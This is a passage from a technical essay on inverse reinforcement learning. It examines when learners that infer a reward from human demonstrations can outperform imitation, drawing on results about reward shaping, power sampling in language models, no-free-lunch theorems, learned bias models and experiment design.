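A result called potential shaping explains why the function v does not affect the planner's decisions. Here v is the potential, a number attached to each state. At every step, the fitted reward adds v for the current state and subtracts γ times the expected v of the next state. At the next step, the reward adds v for the state the player has reached, which discounting multiplies by γ, so the two amounts cancel on average. Over a whole game, only v for the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the player does.

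In the chess example from the previous section, one of the fitted rewards was 0.20 for the pawn push, −0.95 for the knight move and −2.41 for castling, and v was 0, 1 and 2 for the positions that follow. Adding 0.9 times v for the next position gives 0.20, −0.05 and −0.61. The pawn push then leads the knight move by 0.25 and castling by 0.81, as it does when v is 0 everywhere. A planner that considers the whole game therefore gets the right gaps, while one that uses only the immediate reward would get 1.15 and 2.61.

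As Cao and colleagues explain, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding shaping terms to a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every ordinary planning problem. This holds only if the planner uses the discount factor that the shaping terms were built with, and if either the environment stays the same or the shaping terms refer to the state the player actually reaches. Cannell's proposal would change both the discount factor and the world model.

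Suppose the learner fits the reward with a discount factor γ and the planner then uses a larger one, γ′. A little algebra shows that the v terms no longer cancel completely. Besides the constant for the starting state, they leave

(γ′ − γ) × average of [v(s₁) + γ′v(s₂) + γ′²v(s₃) + …]

The more patient planner therefore seeks out states with a high v. Since the demonstrations do not determine v, the planner's behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice made when fitting the reward. Setting v to 0 everywhere avoids this, but the longer horizon then only makes the planner better at finding likely sequences of human actions.

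A change in the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the person reaches the food hall on bus 1 and the café on bus 2. Here are two rewards that fit the lunch record perfectly, again with λ = 1 and no discounting:

| v at the food hall | Taking bus 1 | Taking bus 2 | Eating at any stall | Having soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −2.51 | −0.92 | −0.30 | −0.11 |

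In both cases, v is 0 at the café and the starting point. Under either reward, a planner without the bonus takes bus 2 and has soup on the original routes. Then the bus company swaps the routes. With the reward in the top row, the planner takes bus 1 to the café, for a total of −0.62. With the reward in the bottom row, it takes bus 2 to the food hall, for a total of −1.22, because going to the café now means taking the very unpleasant bus 1. The original record cannot show whether the person dislikes bus 1 or the food at the stalls.

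This matters because one of the main reasons to infer a reward is to predict behaviour in changed circumstances. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their past decisions may stop holding. A reward avoids that problem only if it separates what people want now from what they expect to gain later, and v does not determine that separation.

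The learner could subtract v for the place the bus now reaches rather than the place it used to reach. The shaping terms would then cancel after the swap too, and the planner would take bus 1 to the café for any v. But the remaining reward would still be higher for bus 1 than for bus 2 only because the person took bus 1 more often when it went somewhere else.

### Greedy decoding and the most likely text

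Language models let us test in practice how likely actions differ from likely sequences. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and adding the token involves no chance. Before any further training, the model is a clone of the people who wrote its training text. Its modal policy is to always choose the most likely next token, which is known as greedy decoding. A planner that used the model's log-probabilities as its reward, without a bonus, would instead produce the most likely complete text.

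In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied this target under the name maximum-likelihood sharpening. They prove that greedy decoding finds the most likely response if that response has a probability above one half, because more than half of the remaining probability then lies on the correct next token at every step. Below one half, greedy decoding can fail, as it does with the soup at 36 per cent. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. No known method can do it efficiently for every model.

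They therefore used an approximation called Best-of-N, which draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest probability. In the lunch example, ten draws would include the soup about 99 per cent of the time. Long texts are much harder, because even the most likely text may be extremely rare.

The experiments tested seven models on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science, with N up to 50. Best-of-N was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It was also more accurate than greedy decoding for some combinations, including at least one for each model and each task, but less accurate for others. Correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, which explains why selecting for probability often helped.

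One failure resembles the chess planner's resignation. Each added token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so short responses tend to be more likely. Best-of-N with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on school mathematics selected responses too short to contain the reasoning needed for a correct answer. Huang and colleagues generally found larger gains when they divided the log-probability by the response's length, or when they took the most common final answer instead.

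The most common final answer can differ from the answer in the most likely response, because many responses can lead to the same answer. In the lunch example, soup is the most likely meal, but the food hall is the most likely place the person ate, at 60 per cent, because all its stalls count towards the same answer. Even with a perfect model, the most likely human behaviour therefore depends on whether we count tokens, complete texts or answers.

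### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) aim to sample from what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. A planner produces the same distribution if it uses log-probabilities as its reward and gives the randomness bonus a weight of 1/α. At α = 1 the planner samples like a clone, and as α grows it approaches the single most likely text.

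Low-temperature sampling, which the chess transformers used, applies the power to each token separately, and this can favour the opposite choice from applying it to whole sequences. With α = 2 in the lunch example, squaring the probabilities at each step raises the food hall's share from 60 to 69 per cent, while squaring the probabilities of complete lunches raises the café's share from 40 to 78 per cent. Karan and Du prove the general point and give a similar two-token example. The probabilities they print add up to 0.9, but rescaling them doesn't affect the comparison. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the power distribution differs from the original model mainly at a few clustered decision points where the next token is very uncertain.

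Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for long texts, because rescaling it requires a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with a program that writes a block of text, picks a random position in everything written so far, and rewrites the text from there. The program accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend on the probabilities of both versions. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before moving on to the next block of 192 tokens. Given enough repetitions, the procedure would sample from the power distribution. With these settings, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

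The experiments used small open models and α = 4. The comparison model had undergone reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. These are the percentages of problems that each method solved in one attempt:

| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
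| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, competition mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Power sampling scored higher than low-temperature sampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task that Karan and Du report. But most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from lowering the temperature. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, lowering the temperature accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 percentage points gained, and considering complete texts added the other 5.8.

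Karan and Du found that accuracy on the mathematics problems was highest at an intermediate α of 4, although it changed little above 2. They caution that maximising probability isn't necessarily the best way to reason. A planner that drops the bonus corresponds to an infinite α, so choosing the most likely text may be a mistake even on tasks where likely texts tend to be correct.

Later work raised doubts about whether the power distribution itself causes the gains. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster method with the same target, which develops many partial texts in parallel and periodically copies the more promising ones. It matched or exceeded the original procedure in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that neither method gets close to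 the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. In one run of the parallel method with 64 texts, the final texts had only six distinct beginnings. A simpler procedure that periodically kept only the most likely partial texts reproduced most of the gains.

To test the target directly, Talwar and colleagues trained a model to approximate the power distribution. The reward was the original model's log-probability for the text, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They prove that this training has exactly the power distribution as its optimum. Their experiment therefore carries out the planning step of entropy-regularised IRL with a language model as the demonstrator, a reduced bonus, and v set to 0.

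The trained model came much closer to the power distribution than the sampling methods had, but its accuracy gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. It outperformed low-temperature decoding only where the original model was already reasonably well suited to the task. We would expect this if likely sequences are good only when the demonstrator's habits are good, as in the lunch example.

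Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with greedy decoding, which is the closest available test of likely sequences against the modal policy. They used Karan and Du's procedure with α = 4. On 500 competition mathematics problems, power sampling solved between 1.7 and 3.9 percentage points more than greedy decoding for three small models. On harder problems from the AIME competition, it had no consistent advantage:

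| Model and year of AIME | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling (temperature 0.6) | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

Each year has only 30 problems, and the greedy figures come from a single run, so one problem changes them by 3.3 percentage points. The table can't establish that greedy decoding is better, but it gives no evidence that power sampling is. The sampler may also have worked poorly on these long answers. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 per cent with ordinary sampling to 22.4 per cent with power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so favouring probable sequences does little to prevent it.

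Sharpening can also interfere with majority voting. In the lunch example, most ordinary samples name the food hall, but after sharpening with α = 2, most name the café. If the food hall is correct, sharpening makes the majority vote wrong. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite a study in which sharpening lowered majority-vote accuracy, and *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines how power sampling interacts with rules that combine several answers.

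Training on whether answers were correct helped much more than sharpening. Qwen3-4B solved 73.5 per cent of the 500 problems with power sampling, while a version trained by RL solved 84.4 per cent. On 120 AIME problems from four years, RL raised the share of correct responses from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues then generated responses with the original model, but substituted the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the original model's. This replaced only about 4 per cent of the tokens but raised the share of correct responses to 18.4 per cent.

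Part of that gain came from opening with the word "Alright", as the RL model tends to, which alone raised the original model's accuracy to 13.2 per cent. When the researchers kept this opening but used the original model's most likely token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent. Most of the remaining improvement therefore came from a few places where a reward for correct answers had taught the RL model a better choice than the original model's most likely token.

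## How assumptions about human error let a learner improve on humans

The language model improved at those few places because its training included the correct answers. A learner that has only demonstrations needs another way to tell which human choices not to copy. If it outscores the demonstrator under some reward, the demonstrator did not act optimally for that reward, so part of the recorded behaviour was error. The two people in the lunch example behaved identically but had different goals, so behaviour alone cannot show which choices were errors, and the learner needs a separate assumption to identify them.

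### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved a general version of this. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, they suppose the learner already knows π perfectly, so more data could not help.

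Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof pairs each reward function with a planner that outputs the given policy whatever reward it receives. For example, a chess player who always captures an undefended pawn may want to win, to lose or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, because for each of these goals some planner produces the capture.

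The learner cannot protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Suppose that, under the reward with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10. Reversing the reward swaps them. A learner whose policy earns 4 under the original reward falls 6 short of the best, but under the reversed reward it earns −4 and falls 14 short. A policy that earns 0 falls 10 short under both, and no policy can keep both shortfalls below 10. So for any policy, some reward compatible with everything the person did makes the shortfall at least half of the largest possible one. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, contains this argument. Results like this, which show that no learner can succeed without assumptions, are called no-free-lunch theorems.

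Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple to build:

| Planner | Reward | What a perfect planner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the human's action, 0 for any other | Copy the human |
| Ignores the reward and acts as the human does | 0 everywhere | Anything, because all actions are equally good |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the human's action, 0 for any other | Never do what the human does |

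The top row shows the reward Christiano described in 2015. The other two fit the behaviour equally well, but optimising them would be useless or harmful.

Opposite goals can also explain the same behavior. A player who wants to win and searches three moves ahead would make the same moves as a player who wants to lose but always picks the move that a three-move search rates best for winning. An assistant that concluded the player wanted to lose would help the player lose.

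### Why simplicity and further environments do not settle the question

A preference for simple explanations, the usual way to choose among many, does not rule out any of the three pairs in the table. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward produces the human's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum complexity. Reversing a pair also takes only a few lines, so a person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

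Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than these. It has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, and the policy doesn't contain this information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. This is clearly a bias, but a reasonable pair must also give its exact size and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and can change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair.

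The theorem leaves more room than the paper's title suggests for a simplicity prior to favour the right planner and reward in simple cases, because a constant the theorem treats as small can still make a large difference to prior probabilities. If the prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, and reversing the planner and reward takes 20 bits, the reversed pair starts out about a million times less probable. If a program tries to win by searching three moves ahead, saying so may well be the shortest description of its behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be longer, because they would have to contain that description and add to it. But the ranking would depend on the programming language used to measure length, and observing more games could not correct a wrong ranking. The conjecture is more plausible for a club player, whose habits take far more code to describe than "search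 three moves ahead".

Watching the person in more environments would not solve the problem either, although a second environment can sometimes resolve the ambiguity about v. The reversed pair makes the same predictions as the original pair in every environment. A planner that ignores the reward can include a separate policy for each environment, and Christiano's reward can specify the human's action in each.

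### Identifying the reward when the planner is known

Cao and colleagues' result that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant may seem to contradict this. It does not, because they assume that the planner is known. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement that the environments differ enough into a condition that researchers can check on a computer. Two experts share a reward function and follow entropy-regularised optimal policies π₁ and π₂ in environments with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. The formula from Theorem 1 must give the same reward for both:

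λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

There is one such equation for every state and action, so 1,000 states and 30 actions give 30,000 equations for the 2,000 unknown values of v₁ and v₂. The equations determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when they have rank 1,999, which leaves one degree of freedom for that constant. The environments can even be identical if the experts discount the future differently and actions have sufficiently varied effects.

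Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified, however many experts there are, if the state includes a variable that nobody can influence, such as the weather. A liking for sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every plan, so it never affects a choice. This does no harm to a planner that cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even if the reward itself is not unique.

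All of this depends on the assumed planner. If we assumed instead that both experts reverse their reward before planning, the same equations would uniquely determine the reversed reward. Finding a unique reward therefore doesn't show that the assumption about the planner is right.

### Restricted rewards as a hidden error model

Rolland and colleagues also show that the reward is easier to identify if it must be a weighted sum of a few chosen features. Many researchers do this for convenience, but it amounts to an assumption about error. Suppose a driver slows down near a school, and the features record only speed, collisions and leaving the road. No weighted sum of these can represent concern for children, so the learner must treat slowing down as a mistake.

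A restriction of this kind can be enough to beat the demonstrator. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng had proposed finding a policy with the same discounted feature totals as the expert. Such a policy earns what the expert earns whatever the weights are, so it is never much worse than the expert and never much better. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, added the assumption that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of a feature is never bad. The weights w are then non-negative, and we can scale them to add up to 1. Write μ(ψ) for the feature totals of the learner's policy ψ and μ_E for the expert's. The learner looks for the policy that achieves

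v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The least favourable weights put all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least, so v* is the largest gain the learner can guarantee on every feature at once. If the learner gains 2 on avoiding collisions, 1 on staying on the road and 0.5 on speed, it beats the expert by at least 0.5 whatever the true weights are. Because the learner can always match the expert, v* is never negative.

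To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and finds the optimal policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which the learner did worst relative to the expert, and finds a new policy. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of these policies. With enough demonstrations and rounds, the mixture earns at least the expert's reward plus v*, minus a small error.

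Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features rewarded driving faster, avoiding contact with other cars and staying off the grass.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner trained on the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, who aims for cars and grass | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
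| Learner trained on the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Learner with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both experts' figures exactly. The new method clearly outperformed the bad expert, but it drove the same way with no expert, so the improvement came from the signs of the features rather than the demonstrations. The fast expert did influence the learner. With no expert, the learner drove at medium speed and avoided all collisions, but after watching the fast expert it matched that speed and still hit another car every two seconds. Speed might be all that matters, so driving more slowly than the expert would have broken the guarantee.

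A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire note that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner then imitates the expert.

The guaranteed gain also vanishes in a rich state space, even if the designer knows every sign. (The derivation is worked out here and does not come from their paper.) Suppose there is one feature for each combination of state and action, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. The total for each feature is then the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes the action there. At every step the agent takes exactly one action in one state, so for every policy

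Σ ρ(s, a) = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The learner's totals and the expert's therefore have the same sum, so the differences between them add up to zero. If one difference is positive, another must be negative, so the smallest difference cannot exceed zero. Since v* cannot be negative, it is zero. The learner reaches it only if every difference is zero, which means matching the expert's visits to every state and action. With the 45/35/20 chess players as the expert, the learner would push the pawn 45 per cent of the time, like a sampled clone. Pushing it more often would mean choosing another move less often, and that move might be the only one with any reward.

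A much smaller set of features can have the same effect. If the designer of the driving test had used three features for slow, medium and fast, each with a non-negative weight, exactly one of them would equal 1 at any time. Their differences would add up to zero, so the guaranteed gain would disappear. The original test allowed a gain because it treated speed as a single number, where higher is better.

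### Weighing the prior against the data

Christiano's proposal for Atari is a softer version of the same restriction. It gives the demonstrations less weight and relies on a prior that favours simple rewards, which makes contrived rewards improbable but doesn't exclude them. In the earlier chess calculation, a contrived reward for copying the players started out a billion times less probable than a reward for winning, but overtook it after about 104 choices. The learner can prevent this by limiting the total weight it gives to the players' choices. If it has a million choices and counts each as 0.00007 of a choice, together they weigh only as much as 70 choices, and winning remains the more probable explanation.

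A designer who doesn't already know the goal has no obvious way to find the right weight. Suppose an even simpler reward, for capturing pieces, starts out a thousand times as probable as the reward for winning but fits each choice worse by 0.20 in log-likelihood. With the weight of fewer than 35 choices, the learner infers that the players only want to capture pieces, and above 104 it copies them. At 70 it favours winning over either alternative by roughly a thousand to one. The designer also can't choose the weight by checking which setting gives the best predictions, because, as Christiano pointed out, the learner must rely on the prior more than is consistent with predicting people well.

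Cannell thought that his cap on the complexity of the learned model could also represent people's limited rationality. With a cap on the planner, a learner can treat as a mistake what would otherwise look like a preference. For example, if the planner in a chess model can search only three moves ahead, the learner can interpret a capture that loses to a reply five moves later as a mistake by someone who wants to win.

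However, capping the planner at the size of the human cortex would not exclude the planner that ignores the reward and does what the human does, because a human's policy fits inside a human brain. If only the planner is capped, the learner could also put the description of human behaviour into the reward, so the reward needs a cap too. This seems feasible in Atari, where Cannell expected the score to be a simple function of what is on the screen, but much less so for everything a person values. Even with both caps, the designer has to assume that people are pursuing their goals rather than avoiding them.

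### Learning the error model

Cannell's caps limit how much thinking the planner can do but don't specify what kinds of mistakes it makes. Researchers have also tried listing specific human biases and using data to infer which ones apply. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people walking around a grid with vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. One type of planner was rational apart from random noise. Two others were inconsistent over time, so a nearby doughnut shop could divert them from a longer plan, and only one of these anticipated this. Each type had one version that knew which restaurants were open and one that was unsure, making six planners. The learner inferred a joint probability distribution over the planner and the person's beliefs and preferences.

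Armstrong and Mindermann describe the performance as decent but unsurprising, because the list contained only six planners and none that worked against its own goals. Even so, in one case the learner could conclude only that the person either chose very noisily or failed to anticipate temptation. High noise looks the same as a reward that hardly differs between restaurants, so the learner again could not tell whether the planner or the reward explained the behavior.

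Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner without listing its possible biases. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Twelve simulated agents gave demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One agent was optimal, and five had biases: two forms of inconsistency over time, short-sightedness, and overconfidence or underconfidence about where a step would lead. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. The learner had 8,000 demonstrated policies and assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every grid.

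That assumption doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so the researchers added information in one of two ways. In the first method, the learner was given the rewards on 7,000 grids, used them to learn the planner, and then inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. In the second, it was given none of the rewards. It first trained the planner to behave optimally on simulated grids, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The researchers then had an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum possible reward it earned.

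Averaged over the twelve agents, the method with known rewards earned 89.5 per cent and the one that started from an optimal planner earned 86.4 per cent. The same network earned 67.0 per cent under the assumption that every agent was optimal and 79.7 per cent under the assumption of Boltzmann noise. Learning the bias therefore helped, but using a neural network as the planner reduced the reward earned. With demonstrations from the optimal agent, exact planning with the right assumption earned 98.1 per cent, while the two learned planners earned 86.9 and 88.5 per cent.

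Removing the optimal starting point cut the average share of the reward from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent but improved the predictions. On new grids, the network without the starting point predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network with it. Anyone choosing between them by their predictions would have picked the one whose rewards were nearly useless. The no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect this, since good predictions require only that the planner and reward together produce the agent's actions.

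Shah and colleagues tested only simulated agents, and they caution that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. They measured performance against the maximum possible reward, not the demonstrators' own scores, so the percentages do not show how much better the learner did than one that copied the demonstrators.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each one, so it doesn't need a model of the planner. Given new behaviour and a state, the network predicts the reward in that state, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy. If people in the training examples always point to the left of what they want, the network can learn to place the reward to the right of where they point. The paper proves that with enough training data the resulting policies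 become as good as the available behaviour allows. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network is flexible enough and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm, using up to 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In the hardest set of demonstrations, the hand drew a circle around a consistently wrong position. The score was the average closeness to the goal, with 1 at the goal and 0 at the starting distance. On reaching tasks, the method scored 0.93, close to the 0.96 of an agent trained on the true reward, while a clone scored −0.93, meaning it ended up further away than it began. In another test, the hand merely gestured towards where an object should go. The method scored 0.82 at picking up the object and moving it there, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true reward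 and about zero for cloning and adversarial imitation.

These learners improved greatly on the behaviour they saw, and they corrected errors that appeared in every demonstration, which a majority vote could not have done. But programs generated all the behaviour, and the rule connecting behaviour to reward was the same in training and testing. The labelled rewards supplied the error model. The labelled states also had to cover everywhere the new policy might go, or the network could wrongly infer high rewards elsewhere. In Cannell's Atari test, the corresponding approach would be to learn how people err in games with known scores and then infer the score in a new game. This would work only if people make similar mistakes in the new game.

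### The cost of a wrong error model

Shah and colleagues' experiment also shows how expensive a wrong assumption can be. In this table, the exact planner treats the demonstrator as optimal and has no neural network to introduce errors of its own:

| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes optimal | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% |
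| Overconfident | 97.5% | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% |
| Overconfident, with Boltzmann noise | 8.7% | 7.0% | 84.1% |

Ignoring random noise severely damaged performance, because a learner that assumes optimal behaviour has to treat every random step as deliberate. Ignoring the systematic biases did far less damage. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still shows the learner where that square is. Systematic errors do more damage when they change the destination. In Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, methods that assumed good demonstrations got worse as the hand reached further from the true goal, until they made no progress towards it.

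*Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives an example in which the bias affects timing. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last one. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. The other allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives so much extra weight to immediate costs and rewards that they keep postponing a task they care about. After six days of waiting, the model without this bias assigns a very high probability to finishing the paper being worth less to Alice than the effort. When she writes it, that model explains the whole sequence by a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she values finishing returns roughly to where it started. The model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

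Predictive accuracy may not reveal such a mistake. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts correctly on 99 per cent of the days. A model with the correct goal but small errors about how the person plans could easily score lower.

Theoretical results suggest that these examples are not unusual. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate proved that assuming the wrong behaviour model almost always leads to an incorrect reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour finds the right optimal policies in the limit only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often. This is essentially the condition under which a majority vote succeeds, so assuming Boltzmann rationality corrects only the mistakes that the modal policy would correct without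 inferring a reward. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite Hong and colleagues' result that, with continuous actions, a tiny error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

If a learner models a person's bias correctly, the bias can make the person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A learner that knows about the optimism can infer which reward the person prefers and then plan a safer route. A learner that assumes rationality would instead conclude that the reward was worth the risk of falling in.

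## What an experiment must show to count as outperforming imitation

Cannell proposed training one network to copy recordings of expert Atari play and an identical network to maximise a reward inferred from the same recordings, then comparing their scores. If the reward-trained network scored higher, inferring a reward would have been more useful than copying for that game and amount of data. But the result would not show why. The reward-trained network might have gained by always making the experts' most common choice, by practising in the game while the other network only studied recordings, or by learning to stay alive, which takes no knowledge of the experts' goals. A win with a few hundred recordings would also be weak evidence about Christiano's claim, which concerns unlimited data.

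The test depends on hiding the score, which is difficult because Atari games display it. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) blanked out the score, the number of lives and other clues, such as the oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest. The score can still influence the results if researchers use it to choose which results to report. Brown, Goo and Niekum trained each agent three times and reported the run with the best true score. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

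Brown and colleagues define two standards for outperforming the demonstrator, which are beating the average demonstration and, more strictly, beating the best one. The stricter standard is unsuitable for studying the effect of more data, because it rises with the number of demonstrations. If a player's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten games averages 131 and the best of a thousand averages 165, although the player hasn't improved.

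The demonstrator must also leave room for improvement. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Brown and colleagues prove that the learner beats the average demonstration if

J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

J is the discounted total of true reward, ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the optimal policy and the learner in any feature total. When γ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right side. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can outperform the demonstrator without meeting it, unless the demonstrator is already optimal.

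### The agents to compare

A comparison between two agents cannot separate these explanations. Six agents can separate most of them:

| Agent | What it maximises | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled clone | Nothing | Draws from the predicted human probabilities |
| Modal policy | Nothing | Takes the most likely human action |
| Clone with search | Log-probability of the human's actions | Uses the same search as the strongest reward learner |
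| Reward learner, human-strength planner | Inferred reward | Plans about as well as the demonstrator |
| Reward learner, stronger planner | Inferred reward | Plans further or more accurately |
| Constant-reward agent | 1 for every step | Trains in the same way as the reward learner |

The sampled clone and the modal policy use the same trained network, so adding the modal policy takes almost no extra work. In Atari games, however, Brown and colleagues found that clones without any randomness often got stuck, for example by never launching a new ball in Breakout. Researchers should therefore also test the modal policy with a little random noise. Otherwise, the reward learner may outperform it only because it got stuck.

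The clone with search shows how much a planner can achieve without an inferred goal. In chess, its search must not treat checkmate as desirable, because that would give it the true goal. But if the reward learner's search recognises checkmate, the clone's should too.

Suppose each agent plays the same opponent, with invented results. The sampled clone wins 40 per cent of games, the modal policy 48 and the clone with search 50. The reward learner wins 49 per cent with a human-strength planner and 65 with a stronger one. In Cannell's comparison, IRL would get credit for the full 25-point gap between the sampled clone and the reward learner with the stronger planner. But choosing the most common move accounts for 8 of those points and searching for likely human play for another 2, which leaves 15 for the inferred reward. With the human-strength planner, the reward learner beats the modal policy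 by only 1 point, so the inferred reward helps mainly when a better planner uses it.

### Noise, extra information and restricted rewards

Comparing a method with the modal policy controls for random errors, which are the only errors that assuming Boltzmann rationality would correct. To test whether the method corrects other errors, researchers need situations in which the most common human action is wrong.

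Extra information is harder to control for because it can take many forms, such as which player won, which of two recordings is better, or how people behaved in other tasks with known rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the designer to set an upper limit on how far each demonstrator could fall short of optimal play. Their learner keeps only the rewards that are consistent with all of these limits. They prove that it can recover suitable rewards without a near-optimal demonstrator if the demonstrators are varied enough. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

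This approach can outperform imitation, but it requires knowing how good the demonstrators are under the reward the learner is trying to find. Even then, a constant reward satisfies every declaration, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to choose a useful reward.

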